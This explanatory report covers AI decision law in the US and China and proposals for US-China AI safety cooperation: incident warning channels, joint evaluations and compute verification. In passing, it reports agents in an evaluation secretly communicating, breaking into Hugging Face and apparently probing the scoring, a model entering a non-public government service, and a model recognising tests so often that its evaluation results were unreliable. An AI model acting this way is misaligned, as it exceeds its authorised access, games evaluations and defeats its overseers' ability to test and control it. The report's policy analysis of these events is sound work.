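A larger change concerns discrimination. Since 1977, Regulation B had referred to an "effects test", under which a practice that looked neutral could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, such as women or Black applicants. The test suited algorithms well because a model that isn't given an applicant's race can still penalise the neighbourhoods where Black applicants live, without anyone intending it. Such a model leaves very little direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the agency removed the test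 in a rule published in April 2026, effective 21 July. By then, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency's supervisors were already looking only for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has abandoned 50 years of consistent interpretation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* treats it as an open question whether courts will follow the agency's new interpretation.

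### Jobs, California and Colorado

An effects test is harder to remove from employment law because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to stop relying on such tests where they could, but rejected applicants can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 100 jobs alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In May 2025 a federal judge let his age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40, without deciding whether the software had discriminated. Employers generally don't have to explain a rejection unless they used a background report. New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools, and Illinois requires employers to disclose their use of AI.

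California and Colorado have gone further, and the main duties in both states begin on 1 January 2027. California's rules have formally been in force for a year, but businesses have until that date to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). This part covers important decisions about finance, housing, education, jobs and health care. A business must warn people beforehand and, on request, explain how the system processed their information and what result it produced. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a human who can reverse the decision, with some exceptions for hiring and admissions.

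These protections apply only when there is no real human involvement. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a human reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who just clicks "confirm" would not meet this test, whereas Article 24 leaves that problem open. In *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*, the law firm Wyrick Robbins suggests that businesses consider adding human review so that the rules don't apply. This would benefit the people affected if the reviewers take the job seriously.

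Colorado passed a much more ambitious law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take care to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 and that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, although ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies. The federal campaign against the 2024 law continued after Colorado replaced it. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described a federal proposal that singled it out.

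The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers any automated output that materially influences an important decision, even if a human makes the final choice. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the law, unlike California's, applies to organisations of every size, including nonprofits. After a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. The person can correct wrong facts, though not a score or prediction, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the evidence and not simply default to the system's output.

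Enforcement looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work would take 0.4 of one extra employee. According to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw considers that promise too uncertain and wants businesses to have another year, while EPIC, a privacy group, has asked for stronger rules. A lawsuit by xAI might delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

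### A loan refused by a model

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a $15,000 personal loan. A model rejects the application within seconds, mainly because the applicant's credit file wrongly shows a missed payment, and no employee looks at it.

| What the applicant can demand | Shanghai | California | A state with no AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | An explanation, with no set content or deadline | The specific main reasons | Same as California |
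| The data | A copy of the personal information the bank holds, and two free credit reports a year | The credit agency's name, a free report and the score used | Same as California |
| Correction of the missed payment | Yes, from the bank and the credit agency | Yes, normally investigated within 30 days | Same as California |
| A decision by a human | Yes, by refusing a purely automated one | Usually no such right | No such right |
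| A court case | Yes, if the bank rejects a request or causes damage | Yes, under federal credit law | Same as California |

California's new rules add almost nothing here. As Wyrick Robbins explains, the state's privacy act excludes personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, which normally covers a bank's loan data. The rules would matter more if the same person were applying for a job. In Colorado, from January, the applicant would have the federal rights and could also ask for a human review.

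The American system works well for this particular mistake. The bank names a late payment as a main reason for the rejection, the applicant finds it in the free report, the credit agency corrects it, and the applicant tries again. In Shanghai, the bank may answer that the "overall score is insufficient" (综合评分不足), a phrase familiar to rejected Chinese borrowers. That sort of answer is expressly insufficient under Regulation B, but under Article 24 the borrower would have to argue that it isn't an explanation.

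The comparison changes if the applicant's file is correct but the model is unreasonable, for example because it marks down everyone who recently moved house. An American bank can truthfully give that reason and keep its decision, while a Chinese applicant can refuse the automated result and ask for a person to decide. A 2020 Chinese rule on online bank loans also requires banks to have staff check some automated decisions, but each bank defines what triggers a check.

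### There is no single Chinese citizen score

Western reports have often described a Chinese system that gives every citizen a number and punishes those whose number falls too low. Researchers who have worked through the official documents, among them Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School and Vincent Brussee, formerly of the German think tank MERICS, have found no such national score. "Social credit" is a label for several loosely connected things:

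- Government records of whether companies and, less often, individuals have obeyed the law. Brussee and a colleague found that companies were the main target.
- Blacklists that separate agencies run. The best known is the Supreme People's Court's list of people who have failed to obey a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt.
- Local experiments. The city of Rongcheng gave residents 1,000 points to start with, then added or deducted points for their conduct.
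- Commercial scores such as Ant Group's Sesame Credit, which users join voluntarily, mostly for perks like deposit-free rentals.

Little of this involves AI. A court typically blacklists a debtor for ignoring a judgment, and the software only passes the name to airlines and railways. The consequences can still be severe. By mid-2019 the lists had blocked about 27 million attempts to buy plane tickets. In 2017 the investigative journalist Liu Hu discovered that he could not fly because a court had listed him after a defamation case. Some local governments also punished trivial behaviour such as jaywalking, until the State Council told agencies in December 2020 that they needed a legal basis for blacklists and penalties.

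Chinese surveillance can still be severe, even though the myth is wrong. In 2019, Human Rights Watch took apart a police app used in Xinjiang, where the government has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, and found a system that flagged people for investigation over such things as unusual electricity use. That system is much closer to the myth than Rongcheng's points are.

Article 24 gives people little protection against the state. The privacy law does bind government bodies, but under Article 68 one that breaks it faces a correction order from its superiors and discipline for the officials responsible, not the fines that apply to companies. Wang adds in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that no national Chinese law defines an automated administrative decision. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of 1,317 people red, which stopped them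 from travelling freely. Many of them wanted to protest about frozen bank deposits. Public anger forced an investigation and the party punished five officials, but future victims can't count on scandal and party discipline to bring them relief.

### Judges and risk scores

Chinese courts use AI to transcribe hearings, find similar cases and warn judges whose sentences depart from the usual range. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court said in guidance that AI must never replace a judge, however advanced it becomes. Judges may use its output only for reference, and the parties may decline its help. The rule is clear, but a judge who expects superiors to ask about an unusual sentence may find it safer to follow the warning, and the defendant may never learn of it.

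The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison referred to COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret. The court upheld the sentence, and Loomis never saw how the tool weighted his answers. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not as the deciding factor, and required written warnings about the secret formula and possible bias against minorities.

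The American and Chinese courts accepted nearly the same principle, that a judge may use advice from software but must make the decision. An American defendant can at least appeal openly and see the warnings about the software.

COMPAS also exposed a mathematical difficulty with fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied its scores in a Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23% of white ones. The company replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both could be right, as a made-up example shows:

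| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Later reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Of those, reoffend | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Of those, do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of all non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

A high-risk label is equally accurate in both groups, and the tool correctly flags 60% of reoffenders in each. But someone in Group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label. Soon after the ProPublica study, researchers proved that no imperfect tool can equalise all these measures at once when groups reoffend at different rates, so someone has to make a political choice about which measure matters most.

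### Benefits

Automated decisions by American governments have also done serious harm. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. The state accused tens of thousands of people, often without any human check, and took money from their wages and tax refunds. When it reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings, 93% were wrong. The victims sued, and Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million. They had a remedy that the Zhengzhou depositors lacked, though it took them about seven years to get it.

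Federal agencies now follow an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, which replaced a Biden-era version. Before using AI as a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people, an agency must test the system and assess its impact. It must also provide human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Senior officials can waive these requirements, and the memorandum doesn't cover benefit systems that states run on their own, like the one Michigan used.

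### Where this matters for joint work

These differences would make a common fairness standard hard to write. Article 24 requires fair results, which seems closer to the old American effects test than to the CFPB's new rule. But neither government has decided which measure of fairness a model should meet, and the table above shows that they could choose different ones in good faith.

Agreeing on a surveillance standard would be harder still, because American officials would not endorse one that made Xinjiang's police software look respectable and Chinese officials would not sign one that called it abuse. Narrow technical measurements may still be possible. NIST's face-recognition tests, for example, have compared the error rates of Chinese and American products for years. Such tests measure how accurately a system identifies people, but they do not settle whether the police should use it.

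These laws hardly affect tests of dangerous capabilities. A researcher who checks whether a model can break into a network or help design a pathogen isn't deciding anything about a person, so neither Article 24 nor the Colorado and California rules apply.

An exception could arise if laboratories started sharing the names of users their software had flagged as possibly trying to build a weapon. A biologist whom an American company had wrongly flagged might then lose access to Chinese models too. A Chinese company that acted on the warning automatically might have to explain its decision to the biologist, and a full explanation could show real attackers how to avoid detection. Leaving out the names would avoid most of these problems, as with the attack log.

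## Which safety work can be done together despite the differences?

Joint safety work can be legal and still help a rival too much. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for four kinds of research. The paper uses "cooperation" both for countries that pursue the same goal separately and for countries that do the work together. Separate work needs much less trust, and it makes up most of what the United States and China could start soon.

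### What a rival could gain

Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks:

- Research meant to make models safer may also make them more capable, as training on human feedback did.
- A country that is behind may learn more from the work than a country that is ahead.
- Researchers may have to reveal other secrets. A joint study of how AI could attack power grids, for instance, might require each country to describe its own grid's weak points.
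- A partner may plant a backdoor in shared software, or use shared computers for something harmful.

They then rate each area of research against these risks:

| Research area | Makes AI stronger everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
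| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are written procedures, such as company safety frameworks or rules for reporting incidents. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers.

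Protocols are the most suitable work to do together because people can write them from knowledge both sides already have, without access to a model. Verification is nearly as suitable because an inspector can confirm what a developer has declared without looking for anything new. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over one another's territory, but only with sensors whose resolution they had agreed on beforehand.

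Evaluations are riskier because good testers try to get the strongest possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can also improve it. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers find its limits and also makes it better at many tasks.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they left assessing the benefits of each area to later work. Protocols may look so safe partly because a written procedure has no effect until somebody follows it. The rating for verification covers research into methods. Letting foreign inspectors into a working data centre would be considerably riskier, and Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors could learn about the centre's hardware and security.

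A leading country can gain by sharing safety knowledge. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of its Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. A reliable way to stop an AI model from copying itself might be a modern equivalent.

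### The Singapore agenda

Researchers from both countries have also drawn up a shared list of safety research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the results of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The priorities cover nearly all technical safety research, in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

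Song and colleagues identify "areas of mutual interest", where developers would gain by sharing their work even with competitors, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Their first example is risk thresholds, such as the point at which a model gives too much help with a cyberattack. They cite the Bucknall paper to support cooperation on verification, risk-management standards and some risk evaluations, although Bucknall and his co-authors consider evaluations one of the harder areas for cooperation. The two positions are compatible if only the less sensitive evaluations are shared, and a shared threshold is also closer to a protocol than to a test.

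A second conference in May 2026 updated the list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse as a fourth area, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also listed shared incident reporting as an area of mutual interest. The contributors include staff of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the idea has at least nominal support from people at the companies that would have to report incidents.

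The agreement is real, but the number of contributors makes it look a little stronger than it is. The contributors did not all agree on which problems should come first. Yoshua Bengio and Saad Siddiqui took part in both the Bucknall paper and the 2025 conference, so the two documents are not independent.

### What an incident warning would contain

The incident channel that the governments announced in September requires less sharing than the other joint work now under discussion. The sender must say what is happening, which systems are in danger and how to stop it, but can withhold the model's weights, its training methods and the names of victims. As with the attack log, leaving out personal records avoids most of the data rules. China's ban on sharing details of undisclosed software flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker would still apply, but a warning could name the affected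 product while the maker received them separately.

The most detailed public design for an incident channel comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel for sharing technical facts, without discussing blame or exchanging intelligence. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is needed, whether the cause is a malfunction, misuse, a security breach or unexpected behaviour. A chatbot that spread forbidden political material would not normally qualify, so the definition would remove one of the ambiguities in the September announcement.

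It also excludes problems that build up slowly. Tsinghua CISS has suggested organising the wider dialogue around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse and malfunctions can cause emergencies, but most systemic risks are better suited to ordinary meetings.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American contact point with help from CAISI. China's Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese one with the CAC. The State Department already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which Washington set up to exchange arms-control notices with Moscow. But Elmgren and Koh wrote before the Treasury and China's trade officials took charge of the AI Dialogue. The Asia Society study lists nine American agencies and offices that could contribute and finds that none is clearly in charge.

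Bessent and He Lifeng could keep control of the talks and leave the messages to a desk in each capital, staffed around the clock. Each desk would need a technical specialist on call and permission to send a first warning without waiting for a minister. An official who has to ask Bessent or He Lifeng for approval at night will probably miss the deadline.

**Severity and deadlines.** Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers but do not define them in their preview. A workable version might look like this:

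| Class | Example | First message | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | An agent that its developer cannot stop is attacking outside systems | Within one hour of discovery | Updates every six hours until it stops, then a joint review within 30 days |
| Serious | The developer has stopped an escaped agent but does not yet know what damage it did | Within 24 hours | A written account within 14 days |
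| Routine | A near miss, or a new way around safeguards | At the next scheduled exchange | Discussion between specialists |

China already requires critical infrastructure operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, though that sounds harsh. The hour should begin when the developer discovers the problem, since finding its cause may take weeks.

Some emergencies would leave even less time. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from members of a US-China dialogue that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either capital only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists a hotline among the proposed remedies, along with human control over consequential cyberattacks.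 In such a case the desk could not wait an hour. It would have to send whatever it knew at once, and the military would need a separate line. An article in Lawfare gives the example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, when Washington would want to tell the Chinese military that the drone's actions were unintended.

**Content.** A first warning could fit on one page:

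- what the AI system is doing, and since when;
- which products or networks it has reached or might reach;
- whether it is still running, and what the developer has tried;
- technical signs that help defenders recognise it;
- what the sender does not yet know;
- a specialist who can answer questions.

The technical signs are especially important because a government that launched an attack could also call it an accident. If the warning describes the tools the agent uses and the addresses it connects from, the receiver can check part of the account on its own networks.

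In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing group to agree on definitions before incidents occur and review the incidents afterwards. Their main model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. According to China Daily, Kyle Chan of Brookings would start smaller, with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public. Reviewing a widely reported incident would be a good first exercise, since neither side would have to reveal anything.

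Chinese specialists have identified much the same gaps. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests that the governments could name the departments responsible and clarify which incidents require a warning. His colleague Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for making contact. Elmgren and Koh point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan already lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics. A warning from Washington would therefore at least reach a system that already covers such incidents.

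### Would the Hugging Face break-in have qualified?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had ordered the attack, but a defender who saw hundreds of agents working together might well have suspected that a government was behind it.

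Whether Washington should have warned Beijing depends on how one defines which incidents call for a warning. A break-in at a private company might not meet Bessent's September test of a threat to national security, but it is much closer to his November wording about either side's own models. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, the break-in would probably have counted while the agents were active and nobody knew how far they would go, but not after OpenAI had stopped them.

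China had a practical reason to want to know whether models on Hugging Face had been tampered with. Its developers publish open-weight models there, and people in both countries build products on them. Until someone had ruled this out, anyone who downloaded a model from the platform was taking a risk.

Under the timetable above, the one-hour deadline would have started running when OpenAI knew that its agents were inside another company's systems and could not yet show that it had stopped them all. If OpenAI had learned of the attack only after it ended, Washington would have had 24 hours. The agents' unauthorised communication before the attack would not have required an urgent warning, because it had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI. If anyone had noticed it, it would have been a near miss worth discussing later.

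The American contact point would have needed a report from OpenAI or Hugging Face before it could send the warning. OpenAI's report was the essential one, because Hugging Face might have seen an intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. No general federal AI law required OpenAI to report it. California's slower reporting requirement might not have applied either, because the attack began inside a test and did not kill or injure anyone.

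During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia clearly needed to know about the incident, but China probably did not. A communication line between Washington and Beijing would not help the affected country in such a case, so each government would need similar arrangements with other countries.

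### The unanswered calls

The United States and China have had emergency lines for decades, with poor results. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, which Washington said was a mistake. According to Elmgren and Koh, American calls on the hotline between the two capitals went unanswered. Calls also went unanswered in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. China left a separate military line unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and again during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. Calls on that line require 48 hours' notice, which would make it nearly useless for a fast-moving AI incident.

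China probably stayed silent to show anger, and officials may also have been afraid to speak before their leaders had decided what to say. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), an expert says that China typically prefers private, direct, bilateral communication when it seriously wants to defuse a crisis. The AI channel would suit that preference, but the hotline also suited it, and nobody answered the hotline in 1999.

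Crisis calls between the United States and China do sometimes get through. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart and assured him that the United States was not about to attack. China had not just been publicly humiliated, and it badly wanted the information. An accident at an AI company might be more like the 2020 case than the embassy bombing, unless Beijing already believed that it was under attack.

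The Cold War record on crisis communication is better. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. It carried text, and operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, after Israel mistakenly attacked an American ship, the United States used the hotline to explain why aircraft from an American carrier were flying towards the war zone. In 1971 the two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Their risk reduction centres, agreed in 1987, have also carried routine notices, so the staff have had regular practice.

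These lines worked between enemies, but the task was easier in one respect. Governments owned the missiles and could detect one another's launches, whereas a private company owns a frontier model and may be the only party to know that it has escaped. EconoTimes summarises an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche uses the Cold War contacts as an example but warns that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for notifying each other. Either country could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

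The new channel should likewise use text. A written warning to a staffed desk can be useful even if angry leaders refuse to reply, while a phone call achieves nothing until someone answers. Monthly test messages would also help, because staff who have never handled a routine notice may treat the first real one as a political question. If Beijing closed the channel, a third country such as Singapore could pass messages on.

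Sun argues in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that a warning line does not depend on strategic trust and only requires both governments to recognise that they are vulnerable to the same things. This is a response to the many people who doubt that rivals who distrust each other this much would use the line at all.

Sun's argument explains why each side would want to receive warnings, but less clearly why either would send one. A warning is embarrassing and may reveal what a secret model can do. The United States might also send more warnings than it received, because its companies have the strongest models. But the sender also benefits immediately. If an American AI agent is accidentally attacking a Chinese power grid, Washington urgently needs Beijing to know that nobody ordered it. Self-interest gives a government the most reason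 to report incidents that look like attacks, and the least reason to report a quiet theft of model weights, which it might prefer to hide.

### The companies are missing

A warning line between governments will be slow if companies are slow to report problems to their own governments. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element. Neither government has said how it would involve companies.

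Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said the United States had floated asking labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The texts published after the state visit do not mention this proposal. Direct contact between labs would be quicker than going through two governments, but a company might not know whether the problem was secret or whom the other government would blame.

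NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separate the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports to a government body. Companies could join the exchange directly, through the industry seats that Godek and Elmgren propose for the standing group. In an emergency, they would report to their own government, which would decide what to pass on.

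China could require AI companies by regulation to report an emergency by telephone within an hour. The United States could begin by asking for a promise to do this from each of the five companies that have already agreed to let CAISI test their models. This would not need Congress, but it would leave out any company that refused.

The risk of lawsuits in the United States might be a bigger obstacle to prompt AI warnings than American intelligence agencies. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, the *Los Angeles Times* reported, and a company that expects a lawsuit will want to check every word before it admits anything. Aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it. Congress could similarly prevent plaintiffs from using a prompt AI warning as an admission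 of fault, while still letting them sue over the harm.

### Common ways of testing

Bessent wants the two countries to exchange testing practices. To do so, they would need to share the type of task, the tools and time a model gets, the scoring rule and the result that counts as dangerous. They could withhold the test questions, their best techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and all their results.

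Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has suggested two subjects that suit this kind of exchange, according to China Daily: how to measure the risk of losing control, and how to test models that behave differently once they recognise a test. He also asked how developers can build test environments that will contain a model. Nobody can claim to have solved this after 1,200 agents failed to stay isolated at one of the world's leading labs. Better test environments would also give a rival little help in building a stronger model, though they might help the rival test one.

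Some of the tools for joint safety work already exist. The British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot are open-source platforms for running evaluations, and the international network of AI safety institutes used both in a trial. A Chinese lab could run the same software without the US government's permission or help.

Biological tests are more sensitive because an attacker may learn what to ask from a good set of questions. The two countries could still agree on how to design a study. They might give one group of volunteers a model and another group only internet search, ask both to plan the same harmless laboratory task, and compare the results. Each country could then choose its more dangerous tasks in secret.

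Export controls and secrecy laws matter more here than privacy law. American researchers must check foreign partners against sanctions and trade blacklists, and neither country will share classified knowledge about weapons. American export controls generally do not cover publicly available information, so the simplest precaution is to publish the method. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong model at this stage. He told the same Brookings audience as Sheehan that standards and guidelines were more realistic.

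### The same test on each side's own models

The next step would be for each country to run an agreed test on its own models and share the procedure and a summary of the results with the other. The summary might show only whether each model fell below, near or above an agreed threshold. Neither country would share the models' weights, their full answers or anything that would help an attacker.

Before trusting each other's results, the testers could both try the procedure on the same open-weight model, so that neither government would have to reveal anything about a secret one. Suppose an American and a Chinese lab each give the model the same 200 hacking tasks, and it succeeds at about 30%. If both labs run the test the same way, their results should be within about nine percentage points of each other 19 times out of 20. If one lab reports 31% and the other 50%, they are almost certainly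 running the test differently, and they can compare transcripts to find out why.

The rehearsal cannot show that either side will later tell the truth about its own best model. A government might exaggerate its model's safety to avoid criticism, or hide the model's abilities to avoid alarming a rival. Chinese testers cannot run the closed American models themselves, so they would have to accept the American results or ask for supervised access.

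A model can also make test results unreliable by recognising that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues describe Apollo Research's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model recognised the tests so often that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of whether it was aligned. Two countries could therefore follow the same method honestly and both get the wrong answer.

These tests need no personal data, so the main legal limit is confidentiality. Testers would usually need a developer's consent to share its results. Developers would probably agree more readily to sharing a broad result than a score, because competitors could see from a score exactly how far ahead or behind they are.

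### Checking a promise about a training run

Verification would matter most if the two governments agreed to limit something, such as training runs above a certain size without prior safety tests. They have made no such agreement, but researchers could start studying ways to verify one now.

Large training runs are easier to check than most AI work because they need so many chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law starts to apply, would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. Newer chips would need less time, but a developer would still have trouble hiding the building and its electricity supply.

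Bucknall and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which works roughly as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole run, including the data and the settings.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. They repeat small parts of the declared run on a computer both sides trust, and check that the fingerprints match.

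Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a developer secretly used 5% of its chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 60 would include at least one of those chips about 95% of the time. The developer would have to let a trusted computer read its data and model, but it could keep that computer on its own premises and show inspectors only whether the records matched.

The sample is useless if the developer keeps another 20,000 chips in an undeclared building, so inspectors would also need a reliable count of the country's chips. A developer might also stay below the limit by splitting a run into parts, or improve a model without another large run. Bengio and colleagues add that governments know little about how companies use their models internally, which could hinder international agreements.

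Some of the proposed methods rely on special hardware, and designing it jointly could require American engineers to share chip technology that export controls keep from China. Bucknall and colleagues hope that devices that work with any AI chip could avoid part of this problem. They also worry that one side might build in a backdoor to fake compliance, so they suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find faults.

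In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, but they did not ratify it until 1990, after they had agreed on how to verify compliance. To try out their methods before relying on them, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues suggest trying verification on a shared research cluster. The United States and China could start with a few hundred old chips in a third country, where one team would hide a forbidden training run and the other would try to find it.

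## Does rivalry leave room for cooperation?

The US Treasury runs the AI talks with China, and it also helped write a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting American AI chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the rule on 16 November 2026 and credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). So Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wants the two countries to compare safety tests, is also making it harder for Chinese companies to train the models they would test.

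Bessent sees no contradiction between rivalry and cooperation. He told CNBC that the understanding on human involvement in military decisions has "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reports. The events of 2026 support him on small agreements. An agreement that limited either country's best models would be much more vulnerable to the rivalry, because one country would have to give up part of its lead.

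### Chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Trump administration refused to enforce that system and has now formally cancelled most of it.

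In January 2026 Washington began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. The H200 is powerful, though not Nvidia's best chip. By 11 May, days before Trump met Xi in Beijing, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

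The public learned these numbers when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licence records on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

In July the Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia has since stopped shipping them. Bessent says Chinese companies placed few orders because China is trying to build its own chips. Beijing may also have held up purchases, since Nvidia was still seeking Chinese government approval to sell the H200 there in May.

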